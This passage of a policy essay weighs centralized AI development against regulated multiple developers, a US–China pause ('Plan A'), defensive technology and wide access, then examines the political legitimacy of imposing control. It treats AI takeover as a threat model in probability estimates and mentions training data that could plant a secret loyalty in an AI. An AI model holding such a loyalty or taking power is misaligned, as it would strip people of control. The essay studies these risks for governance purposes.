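Neither of these arrangements would stop a race with China. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes a way to stop one without merging any developers. It presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, explained its four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

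- **Buy time.** The two countries ban intelligence explosions, so AI improves every year but at a more ordinary pace.
- **Make research public.** Developers publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centers. Customers' conversations stay private, and Axios' *First look* adds that companies keep their model weights secret.
- **Spread AI widely.** Slower companies and countries can catch up because nobody has an explosion or secret methods.
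- **Keep the deal reversible.** If it collapses, the countries destroy the data centers built since it began. Otherwise a new race would run on perhaps ten or 100 times as much computing power and go even faster.

The deal would start with the United States and China, and eventually include every country with a major AI program or an important part of the chip supply chain. Development would pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperformed the best human experts. Large numbers of those systems would then help solve alignment, and the pause could continue indefinitely if they failed. Even under the deal, only 8% of Americans would have jobs by 2036, and countries would have to limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

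Inspectors would have a manageable number of places to watch, because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. Kokotajlo's team expects the first monitoring equipment to cost a few billion dollars, and later equipment to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data center. Even a secret project that controlled all the undeclared chips would have about a hundredth of the computing power of everyone else, but it could use all the research that everyone else published.

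The plan guards against concentrated power mainly by having no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and other countries verify what those companies do. By the time of the pause, companies in several countries sell similar AI. Kokotajlo compares the public information about this AI to the ingredients label on food. If developers also published their training data, anyone could search it for examples that teach an AI a secret loyalty.

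Critics say that publishing everything defeats the purpose of slowing down. The plan restricts huge data centers but lets ideas spread, so researchers could publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and nobody could then take the method back. A new technique might also make models whose weights are already public much more dangerous. Defenders answer that most improvements in methods work only at large scale, and that companies will search for them less if they can't keep them secret. But even a few months' lead could be profitable, and one method that works at small scale could be enough to undermine the plan.

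A national regulator could also be too lenient. It might approve research that made models more capable while describing it as an improvement for users. Other countries would then have to decide whether to end the deal over a small breach, and many such breaches could add up to a race.

The political objection also gives a reason to expect centralization. One reader of the announcement replied that the American government would probably just take over the AI companies. Politicians competing to sound tough on AI would find a takeover easier to explain than a treaty, and the Defense Production Act might give them the authority. A government frightened enough to accept Plan A might well think AI too dangerous to leave to private companies.

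The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. That doesn't necessarily make it a worse goal than a national project. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 50% without either plan, r is 0.5, and the chance of lasting power concentration is 10% with several projects and 25% with one. A 10% chance of adopting Plan A, which would lower the risk of takeover to 15%, reduces the expected loss by 3.3 points. A 50% chance of creating a national project that lowered the risk to 40% reduces it by only 2.5 points. If the national project lowered the risk to 35% instead, pursuing it would reduce the expected loss more than pursuing Plan A.

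Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. For example, a law could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving only 20% for research. He expects this to slow China as well, because much Chinese progress builds on American progress. Other countries could watch such a rule work before agreeing to anything.

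### Defensive technology and distributed power

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants to make the world harder to attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and more secure software. He takes two dangers seriously: AI that kills everyone, and a totalitarian world government that nobody can escape. He thinks a naive response to the first danger, giving all the power to one organization, would create the second.

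Better defenses would let the world survive more mistakes. If they stopped nine attacks in ten, ten developers would be roughly as dangerous as one developer without defenses. Unlike a merger, better defenses would also protect people from an attack by the leading project. But developers would need to build them before the attacks happened, and they would need to work against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

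Buterin himself points to a problem with relying on several developers to balance one another. If all their AI improves at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same, but if the growth rate rises, a small lead becomes larger. Suppose AI's capability doubles after six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the last. A developer three months ahead of its rival is then twice as capable after nine months, three times as capable after ten and a half, and five times as capable about three weeks after that. Defensive technology would have to protect the world from the leader as well as from everyone behind it.

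*All Watched Over* argues that people have to build the distribution of power into AI from the start. The essay recalls the California computer hobbyists of the 1970s, who disliked the giant machines made by companies like IBM and helped bring about the personal computer. AI is moving in the opposite direction, toward bigger and more expensive systems, and the essay accepts that power could become concentrated by default. It still argues that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including AI itself. Laws and institutions can determine who benefits from a technology even when only a few companies can afford to build it.

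Its most important claim for this debate is that centralized means may not lead to a decentralized future, just as violent revolutions often end in authoritarian rule. This casts doubt on any plan to centralize AI for the dangerous years and share it afterwards. Intelsat is a partial counterexample, since the United States gave up its majority, but the United States had much less to lose than the leaders of an AGI project would.

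The essay also warns that trying to eliminate every risk would fail and take away people's freedom. This is a good argument against unlimited emergency powers, but a weaker one against limits on the few largest training runs, because such limits would affect most people's freedom very little.

### The case against many holders

People who fear the spread of AI more than its concentration argue that the kinds of balances of power seen in history won't last once superintelligence exists. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but AI that can improve itself and invent weapons gives its owner a way to get more, so a balance that holds today might be gone next month. An attacker would need only one new weapon that worked, so defenders would have to anticipate every one. Whoever attacked first might win permanently, which would favor the most ruthless.

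Preventing this would mean checking what everyone did with their AI. As chips and factories became smaller and more efficient, inspectors would have to search more places, until they were watching almost everything. Whoever ran that system would have the kind of power that distributing AI was supposed to prevent. Letting one actor keep stronger AI to police the rest would not help, because that actor could use it against them. On this view, concentrating power is dangerous, but less so than the alternative, particularly if secure rulers tend to become kinder.

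This argument gets stronger as the number of holders grows. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of using AI for mass destruction. With five holders, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.5% a year. With 1,000, it is about 63%. The argument is very strong against giving everyone unrestricted superintelligence and much weaker against five licensed companies that sell restricted access. Even five would be too many if they kept such AI for long, since the risk would reach nearly 10% after 20 years, compared with about 2% for a single holder with the same yearly risk.

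Regulation can limit the development of dangerous models to five companies only if nobody publishes the weights of equally dangerous models. At present, models with public weights are a few months behind the best ones, so a regulated group of American companies would soon have thousands of unregulated competitors. Any plan for several developers therefore needs a limit on publishing the weights of models above some level of capability, and China would have to accept it. A single American project would need the same limit, because its monopoly would mean little if a Chinese company published the weights of a similar model three months later.

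Those who make this argument concede that sharing today's models widely is probably good for safety, and that a slowdown or pause would be better than either concentration or proliferation. They also allow that many parties might jointly run a monitoring system that uses encryption and AI anyone could inspect to answer security questions without revealing private information. If that worked, surveillance would not have to create a single ruler, but nobody has shown that it would work against a superintelligent opponent.

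### How much central power the alternatives need

None of the alternatives can reliably prevent AI takeover unless someone can stop a training run, and that power can be abused. A president could block every company except a friend's, or approve new models only for companies that agreed to build robots loyal to him. Officials who reviewed models before release would also have access to AI before the public did. The Fable shutdown showed how quickly a government can use such power on doubtful legal grounds.

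| Arrangement | What someone has to enforce | Who has the best AI | Main danger from the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules and audits | Limits on training and use at a few companies, and on publishing dangerous weights | Several companies | Favoring one company, or trading approval for obedience |
| Separate pretraining project | A ban on other frontier pretraining, and limits on the project itself | The project, with companies slightly behind | Ignoring what the project does internally |
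| Plan A | Limits on large data centers in every participating country | Companies in several countries | Protecting cheating by its own companies |
| Defensive technology with wide access | Little at first, but perhaps almost everything once anyone can build dangerous weapons | Many people, unless one developer pulls ahead | Surveillance of everyone |
| Single project | A ban on frontier training by anyone else | The project | Using the AI to take power |

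A single project needs much of the same surveillance as several developers would, because someone has to keep outsiders from training a rival system. If dangerous AI eventually needs only a small room of chips, inspectors will have to search small rooms whether there is one legal developer or five. The extra surveillance needed with several developers is mostly inside the companies themselves, where employees have already agreed to some monitoring. It therefore seems wrong to treat all of the surveillance as a drawback of having several developers.

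The larger difference is that a regulator can stop AI without having the best AI. Its leaders would need a company's help to seize power, and the other companies might have the means to resist. If the regulator took over the companies' models in an emergency, most of that protection would disappear.

The enforcer's powers could still narrow the regulated developers' advantage. A 16.1% chance of takeover would match a single project with strong checks only if enforcement added nothing to the 10% chance of lasting power concentration. If enforcement raised that chance to 11%, the rules would have to cut the chance of takeover to 15.7%. If it raised it to 12.5%, regulated developers would lose their whole advantage and have to be as safe from takeover as the project.

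Governments can reduce this drawback by dividing the power to stop training runs. A national regulator, a court and a foreign inspector could each be allowed to halt one, but none of them could order a company to build anything. Some halts would be mistakes, but someone mainly worried about takeover should be willing to accept a few. Dividing control of a project is harder, because its managers have to make decisions every day and somebody has to be in charge of the AI.

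## Whether anyone has the right to impose centralized control

Centralizing AI development means stopping other people from building AI, whether a regulator halts some training runs or a single project takes over all of them. Good results may not be enough to give anyone the right to do that. A surgeon who knows that an operation would save a patient's life still has no right to operate if the patient refuses. Similarly, companies and governments may have no right to impose centralized AI development, even if it would lower the total risk.

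According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the philosopher A. John Simmons thinks that having a state is justified if it is morally better than having none, but that a particular state has a right to its citizens' obedience only if they actually consented to it.

Legitimacy can also mean that people believe an institution has the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish this belief from actually having the right. An AI project's popularity therefore doesn't establish whether it has the right to rule. Belief still matters in practice because people who think a project is illegitimate are more likely to leak its secrets or resist it. Buchanan and Keohane also treat legitimacy as a lower standard than justice, so an institution can be unfair in some ways and still deserve support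 while people try to reform it.

### Where legitimacy comes from

John Locke thought political power depends on the consent of the people under it. David Hume objected that nearly all states began in violence and that hardly anyone ever agreed to theirs. Many later philosophers have therefore asked whether people would agree under ideal conditions. A supporter of centralization could say that everyone would accept a single project if they understood the danger. Simmons would reply that this shows at most that the project is a good idea.

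Legitimacy can also come from a fair procedure. People who lose a vote have a reason to accept the result if they had an equal say. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can recognize. John Rawls wanted rulers to justify their power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies such theories to rule by a superintelligence and finds that better policies would not settle whether it had the right to govern. Human leaders who relied on AI reasoning that nobody could follow would have a similar problem.

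Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into three parts: standards for those in power, information about whether they meet those standards, and penalties if they don't. Those in power must also be accountable to the right people. The World Bank has traditionally answered to its biggest donors, which does little for the people affected by its decisions. A national AI project that answered only to the president would have the same problem.

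Some philosophers base legitimacy on good results. Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives do what they already have reason to do more reliably than they would by judging for themselves. Every developer has reason not to cause human extinction, so if a single project were better at avoiding it, developers might have a duty to obey that project. Critics of such views answer that knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone authority over them, just as an expert on nutrition has no right to choose the neighbors' meals.

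### Four objections

People who doubt that anyone may centralize AI development can make four separate arguments.

| Objection | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A single project would make irreversible decisions for everyone | Nobody may make such decisions for people who had no part in them | Nobody may create the project without the public's agreement |
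| Disputed risk | The case for the project depends on risk estimates that experts dispute | A small group may not impose its own disputed estimates on everyone else | Those estimates do not give the group a right to centralize |
| Secrecy | Power is legitimate only if outsiders can check how its holders use it | A single project would hide its most important work from outsiders | The project would be illegitimate |
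| Sovereignty | A project with a decisive strategic advantage could overrule any government | No country may take away another's power to govern itself | No country or coalition may build such a project without the others' agreement |

### Deciding for people who had no say

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) make the consent objection against today's AI companies. They think the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all, because AGI would change everyone's life. Instead, a few people at a few companies are deciding. Lazar and Pascal deny that AGI is inevitable, noting that societies have chosen to hold back human cloning. *The Right to AI* (2025) extends the argument to narrower choices, such as how developers use data and what goals they give their systems.

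Some companies ask the public how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but distinguish it from democratic control, because the company still chooses which questions to ask. A single project could hold hundreds of public meetings about its AI's values without asking the public whether it should build superintelligence.

The objection is stronger because the decision may be permanent, whereas voters can usually repeal a law they regret. On Rawls's reading of Locke, people have to consent when a government is founded, and then keep judging how it performs. A centralized project could win a vote at the start, but if it later gained a decisive advantage, its leaders might have no reason to respect further votes.

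Supporters of centralization reply that leaving AI to private companies is not a neutral choice, since nobody consented to a race between them either. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) warns that AGI could make the state despotic, but could also weaken the state's legitimacy as private actors grew stronger.

This reply shows that racing is illegitimate too, but not that a single project would be legitimate. A government may stop a factory from poisoning a river without gaining the right to run the factory. A government that stopped all frontier training would protect people from a risk they never accepted, but one that stopped everyone else and carried on in its own laboratory would still expose them to such a risk, even if a smaller one. The lack of consent therefore counts much more against a single project that builds superintelligence than against a pause. *An International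 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a prohibition that might last for decades. It admits that enforcement would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but considers that risk lower than the one on the current path.

An open vote in Congress on whether to build AGI, and under what conditions, would partly answer the objection to a national project. But people in other countries would have no vote. Lazar and Pascal suggest a strong public laboratory working alongside private developers, which would not centralize development.

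They also doubt that one vote would be enough. If AGI governed better than people did, voters and officials would be tempted to hand it one decision after another, until it was setting society's priorities. Experience with automation suggests that people stop using the controls they have. Self-government could then end without a coup or a misaligned AI, even under a project voters had approved.

### Acting on a disputed risk

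*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction borrow the authority of science, help justify leaving AGI in a few hands, and draw attention away from present harms. The warnings could have these effects even if they are sincere.

Fear of AI extends beyond a small group, however. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Grace and colleagues on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey is too old to show what researchers think of today's models, but it shows that the worry was widespread and that researchers were deeply divided.

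Doing nothing also relies on somebody's estimate of the risk. If companies continue to race, everyone lives with the risk that the companies consider acceptable. Governments often have to act before experts agree, so disagreement alone can't be a reason not to intervene.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate if the threat to life is enormous, democracy is failing to deal with it, and the evidence about what to do is strong enough. Even someone who thinks AI already meets the first two conditions would struggle to show that it meets the third, because experts haven't agreed on how much a single project would reduce the risk of AI takeover.

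Expertise also can't settle how much risk is worth taking. Brinkmann (2025), in *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, notes that every society lives with some crime and disorder, and that the crucial political question is how much its citizens will accept. An AI researcher may know better than a nurse whether the chance of takeover is 5% or 20%, but has no more standing than the nurse to say whether curing diseases sooner would be worth a 5% chance of takeover.

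The Condorcet jury theorem is one argument for asking the public even about facts. If 101 voters each independently have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but this falls to about 16% if each voter has only a 45% chance. A public vote on how likely AI takeover is would help only if people were more likely than not to judge it correctly and didn't all make the same mistake. Hélène Landemore argues for including many people because a diverse group can notice things that a group of similar experts overlooks. This is a good argument against letting AI researchers design a single project by themselves.

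### What a project may keep secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argued against secret development in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He wrote that secrecy makes loss of control more likely, because fewer experts can look for mistakes, and that it helps a few insiders gain power before anyone else can object.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a powerful institution is doing harm, but they do know whether it answers their questions. Buchanan and Keohane therefore say people should presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information they need to judge it.

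Supporters of a single project can reply that some secrets protect the public, since publishing a model's weights would make it available to terrorists and rival governments. This is a convincing reason to hide weights and some training methods, but not to hide what the models can do, whose orders they obey, or why the project thinks they are safe. Some cases are harder to judge, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals as well as the project's critics.

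Inspectors with security clearance could look at the rest, but a legislator who learned of a danger in a secret briefing could not campaign on it. A better rule would let inspectors publish their conclusions without the details, for example that the project had continued training after they advised it to stop.

Buchanan and Keohane also want information to reach people who might challenge the standards themselves. Suppose a project has to keep the chance of AI takeover below 1% at each stage. Its supervisors need enough information to check that it does, and other citizens need enough to argue that 1% is too high or that the project's leaders should not calculate the risk themselves.

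### Countries outside the project

Forethought thinks the first AGI project might become a world government. If it did, it would rule billions of people who had no vote in it. Other countries might keep their flags and parliaments, but they would govern themselves only as long as the project let them.

Getting every government to agree would not fully solve this. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that violates its people's rights has no legitimacy to pass on to an international body. A weak country's agreement is also hardly voluntary if refusing would seriously harm it. Their example is the World Trade Organization, which countries have to join to take part fully in the world economy. The trade ban in the proposed AGI coalition would put countries under similar pressure.

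However, requiring every country's consent would give each dictator a veto. A worldwide vote isn't possible, because no global institution could hold one and many states would not let their citizens vote freely. Buchanan and Keohane instead presume that an international institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it, but they don't think this consent is enough, because democracies tend to neglect foreigners. By this standard, a coalition of democracies would have a better claim to impose control than the United States alone, but it would still have to give outsiders a hearing.

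Supporters of a coalition propose giving outsiders interim terms and a share of the benefits. Forethought also points out that even a global vote would exclude most of the beings who matter morally, because they are not yet born. This weakens the case for a global vote over a coalition, but it doesn't justify ignoring the people alive now.

Paying outsiders would address the complaint that they would be poor, but not the complaint that someone else would rule them. A promise to respect their sovereignty would address the second complaint only if they could enforce it after the project had gained a decisive advantage. Outsiders would therefore need some power beforehand, such as control of chips that the project depends on. The sovereignty objection is weaker if the alternative is a race, because the winner could also overrule other countries and would have promised them nothing.

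### Emergency powers

Supporters of centralization can also argue that the danger is too urgent for ordinary standards. The best version of this argument comes from *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga 2021), which divides legitimacy into two levels. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to keep its people safe, now and in the future. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use power in ways they find acceptable, which in most modern democracies means respecting elections and individual rights. When the two conflict in an emergency, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because nobody can enjoy rights in a society that has collapsed.

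Examples include Abraham Lincoln's suspension of constitutional rights during the American Civil War and the limits on movement during the Covid pandemic. Mittiga presents his argument as a warning to prevent emergencies, not as a recommendation of authoritarian rule. Applied to AI, his argument makes legitimacy a reason for control, because a government that let companies race toward a real risk of extinction would be failing at its most basic task and so losing legitimacy.

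Mittiga suggests three limits on emergency powers, and a single AI project has trouble with each.

- **Necessity.** No other workable option remains. If licensing, common rules or a pause could make people about as safe, a monopoly fails this test.
- **A reasonable chance of success.** A project that kept rushing because of China might not have one.
- **Proportionality.** The powers go no further than the danger requires. Control over the largest training runs could pass, but control over what everyone uses AI for probably could not.

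A government also can't claim emergency powers against a danger it is creating. Mittiga's example is Chile in 2019, where the government sent militarized police against student protests and then declared martial law as the unrest grew. He considers its emergency measures illegitimate because the government was the main threat to safety and peaceful solutions were still available. A government racing to build superintelligence would be in a similar position if it cited the danger of superintelligence to justify taking control.

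Brinkmann, reviewing Mittiga's later book, accepts that the threat of total catastrophe may override ordinary morality. He doubts that the argument works as simply for lesser dangers, where people must weigh safety against other things they value. A 50% chance of extinction within three years would plausibly justify extreme measures. A 2% chance over several decades would still be terrible but would leave time to debate what people were willing to give up.

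History suggests that emergency powers are safer with limits on who holds them and for how long. In the Roman Republic, the people who declared an emergency did not use the powers themselves. A dictator took office for a particular task, normally for no more than six months, and Mittiga adds that the Senate regularly reviewed these powers. The system broke down when Sulla and later Julius Caesar, who had armies loyal to them personally, became dictators without the usual time limit. In Germany, the emergency article of the Weimar constitution gave the government a legal route to fascism. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* stresses that formal law is only one of the restraints on a ruler in an emergency.

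A decisive advantage in AI could remove most of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | In an ordinary emergency | After a project gains a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A declared purpose and end date | Opponents and courts can hold the leaders to it | The leaders can ignore it, because nobody can make them leave |
| An outside body that can end the powers | Soldiers and officials carry out its decision | AI workers may obey only the project's leaders |
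| Informal resistance | Staff can quit, soldiers can refuse orders and the public can strike | The project no longer needs their work |
| A clear end to the danger | The war or epidemic ends | Leaders can always say that someone might still build dangerous AI |

The emergency argument can therefore justify powers to stop training runs, secure existing models and pay for safety research, as long as courts or legislators can end those powers. The powers should lapse unless legislators vote to renew them, so that they end if the legislature deadlocks. But the argument doesn't justify using them to build superintelligence, because success could make the powers impossible to end. If the people running the project wanted to build it, they would need new approval while the public could still refuse.

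Physical checks such as the allies' kill switches might preserve some outside power for longer, but mainly before the project builds superintelligence.

### Whether AI safety advocates are seeking power

Even people with good motives can look as if they are trying to take control. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that increase their power, whatever their reasons. For example, they raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire people who share their worries, and try to keep research and model weights from being released.

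Ngo thinks AI safety advocates seek power more than most advocacy groups do because they focus on results, feel great urgency, and often believe that the rest of the world will act too late. Outsiders can't check the advocates' motives, so they look at who would gain power. He says this has already caused a backlash, including a movement to speed up AI and publish models openly. By his reasoning, a plan to put all frontier AI under one project would provoke much more suspicion, and a private plan for a pivotal act even more.

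Critics replied that OpenAI was seeking far more power than the people Ngo was criticizing. He had partly anticipated this, saying the public already expects companies to seek power. Others thought his comparison with other movements relied on impressions, since environmental groups also want to reorganize society. They also argued that asking a government to restrict AI is different from seizing control oneself. The distinction is fair but less clear when the advocates expect to advise the regulator or run the project.

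Ngo warns against believing that it is one's own job to ensure a good outcome, because it leads people to try to control everyone else, which backfires. He does not say that seeking power is always wrong. He recommends informing the public, designing ways to keep power from concentrating, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that the field may need a broader base of supporters to achieve its goals. A later critic of Ngo's post thinks people who give this kind of advice underestimate political polarization, since issues that reach the wider public in the United States tend to divide the parties. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, which responds to a different post by Ngo, argues for working with the people who have money and power instead. That might get a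 project built sooner, but it would make the consent objection harder to answer.

Supporters of centralization could earn more trust by agreeing not to lead the project or choose its leaders. Someone who supports a single project only if people they favor run it is asking the public to accept those people as rulers, as well as a safety measure.

### What the public wants

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. But a petition counts only the people who chose to sign it, so it can't show what share of the public agrees. The same is true of a 2025 poll in which 46% of *Live Science* readers said AI development should stop because of the risk to humanity's existence.

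Support for a halt also doesn't establish support for centralization, since someone who wants a halt might accept a single project as the next best thing or might think it worse than the present race. A survey measuring support for centralization would need a representative sample and a choice among realistic options, such as regulated companies, a national project, a coalition and a pause. It would also have to describe the dangers of both concentrated power and AI takeover, because mentioning only one would bias the answers.

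### Whether a large cut in risk can outweigh the objections

People who judge institutions only by their results think safety can outweigh any of these objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia names Richard Arneson and Steven Wall among the philosophers who assess democracy this way. They hold that an institution can give up some political equality and still be legitimate if the outcome is better overall. Raz also ties legitimacy to how well an authority serves people, so a project that clearly protected them better could have a right to rule without their consent.

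Mittiga would allow safety to take priority only in a real emergency and only within limits. Buchanan and Keohane also allow exceptions to their usual standards. They say an institution that fails one of these standards might still be legitimate if nothing better is feasible, having no institution would be bad enough, and the institution is able and willing to correct the failure. But they wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which don't try to monopolize force. A project that could disarm every army should have to meet a stricter standard.

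Simmons, by contrast, does not weigh safety against consent. He could agree that centralizing was best and still deny that the project had a right to be obeyed. Developers might have good moral reasons to stop training, such as the danger to other people, but the project's order would not by itself create a duty to stop.

Philosophers who value democracy for more than its results set a stricter standard. Thomas Christiano thinks it matters that a decision treats people as equals, and that benefiting them doesn't make up for failing to do so. Lazar and Pascal say that preventing extinction would not be enough to make AGI safe for democracy. They do not say what people should do if the only way to prevent extinction were undemocratic.

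Someone who thinks that safety can sometimes outweigh legitimacy can count a lack of legitimacy as a loss in the earlier comparison. Suppose r is 0.5 and an AI takeover would be a loss of 100 points.

| Case | Loss with several projects | Loss with one project | Largest legitimacy cost that still favors one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk falls from 20% to 15%, strong checks | 24.0 | 20.3 | 3.7 |
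| Takeover risk falls from 50% to 25%, weak checks | 52.5 | 34.4 | 18.1 |

A reader who thinks imposing the project without consent is as bad as a 10% chance of AI takeover would reject it in the first case and accept it in the second. The 10% covers only how much less legitimate the project is than racing, since racing without consent is also bad. A reader who thinks no benefit can justify imposing the project would reject it in both cases.

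In practice, governments can probably avoid much of this conflict by asking the public first. Surgeons may operate without consent when a patient is unconscious, but the public can be asked. Merging the companies would probably take a year or more, which is long enough for a public debate and a vote in Congress. If superintelligence were only weeks away, there might be no time for a vote, but there would be no time to merge the companies either. The government could still order companies to stop training and ask the public what should happen next.
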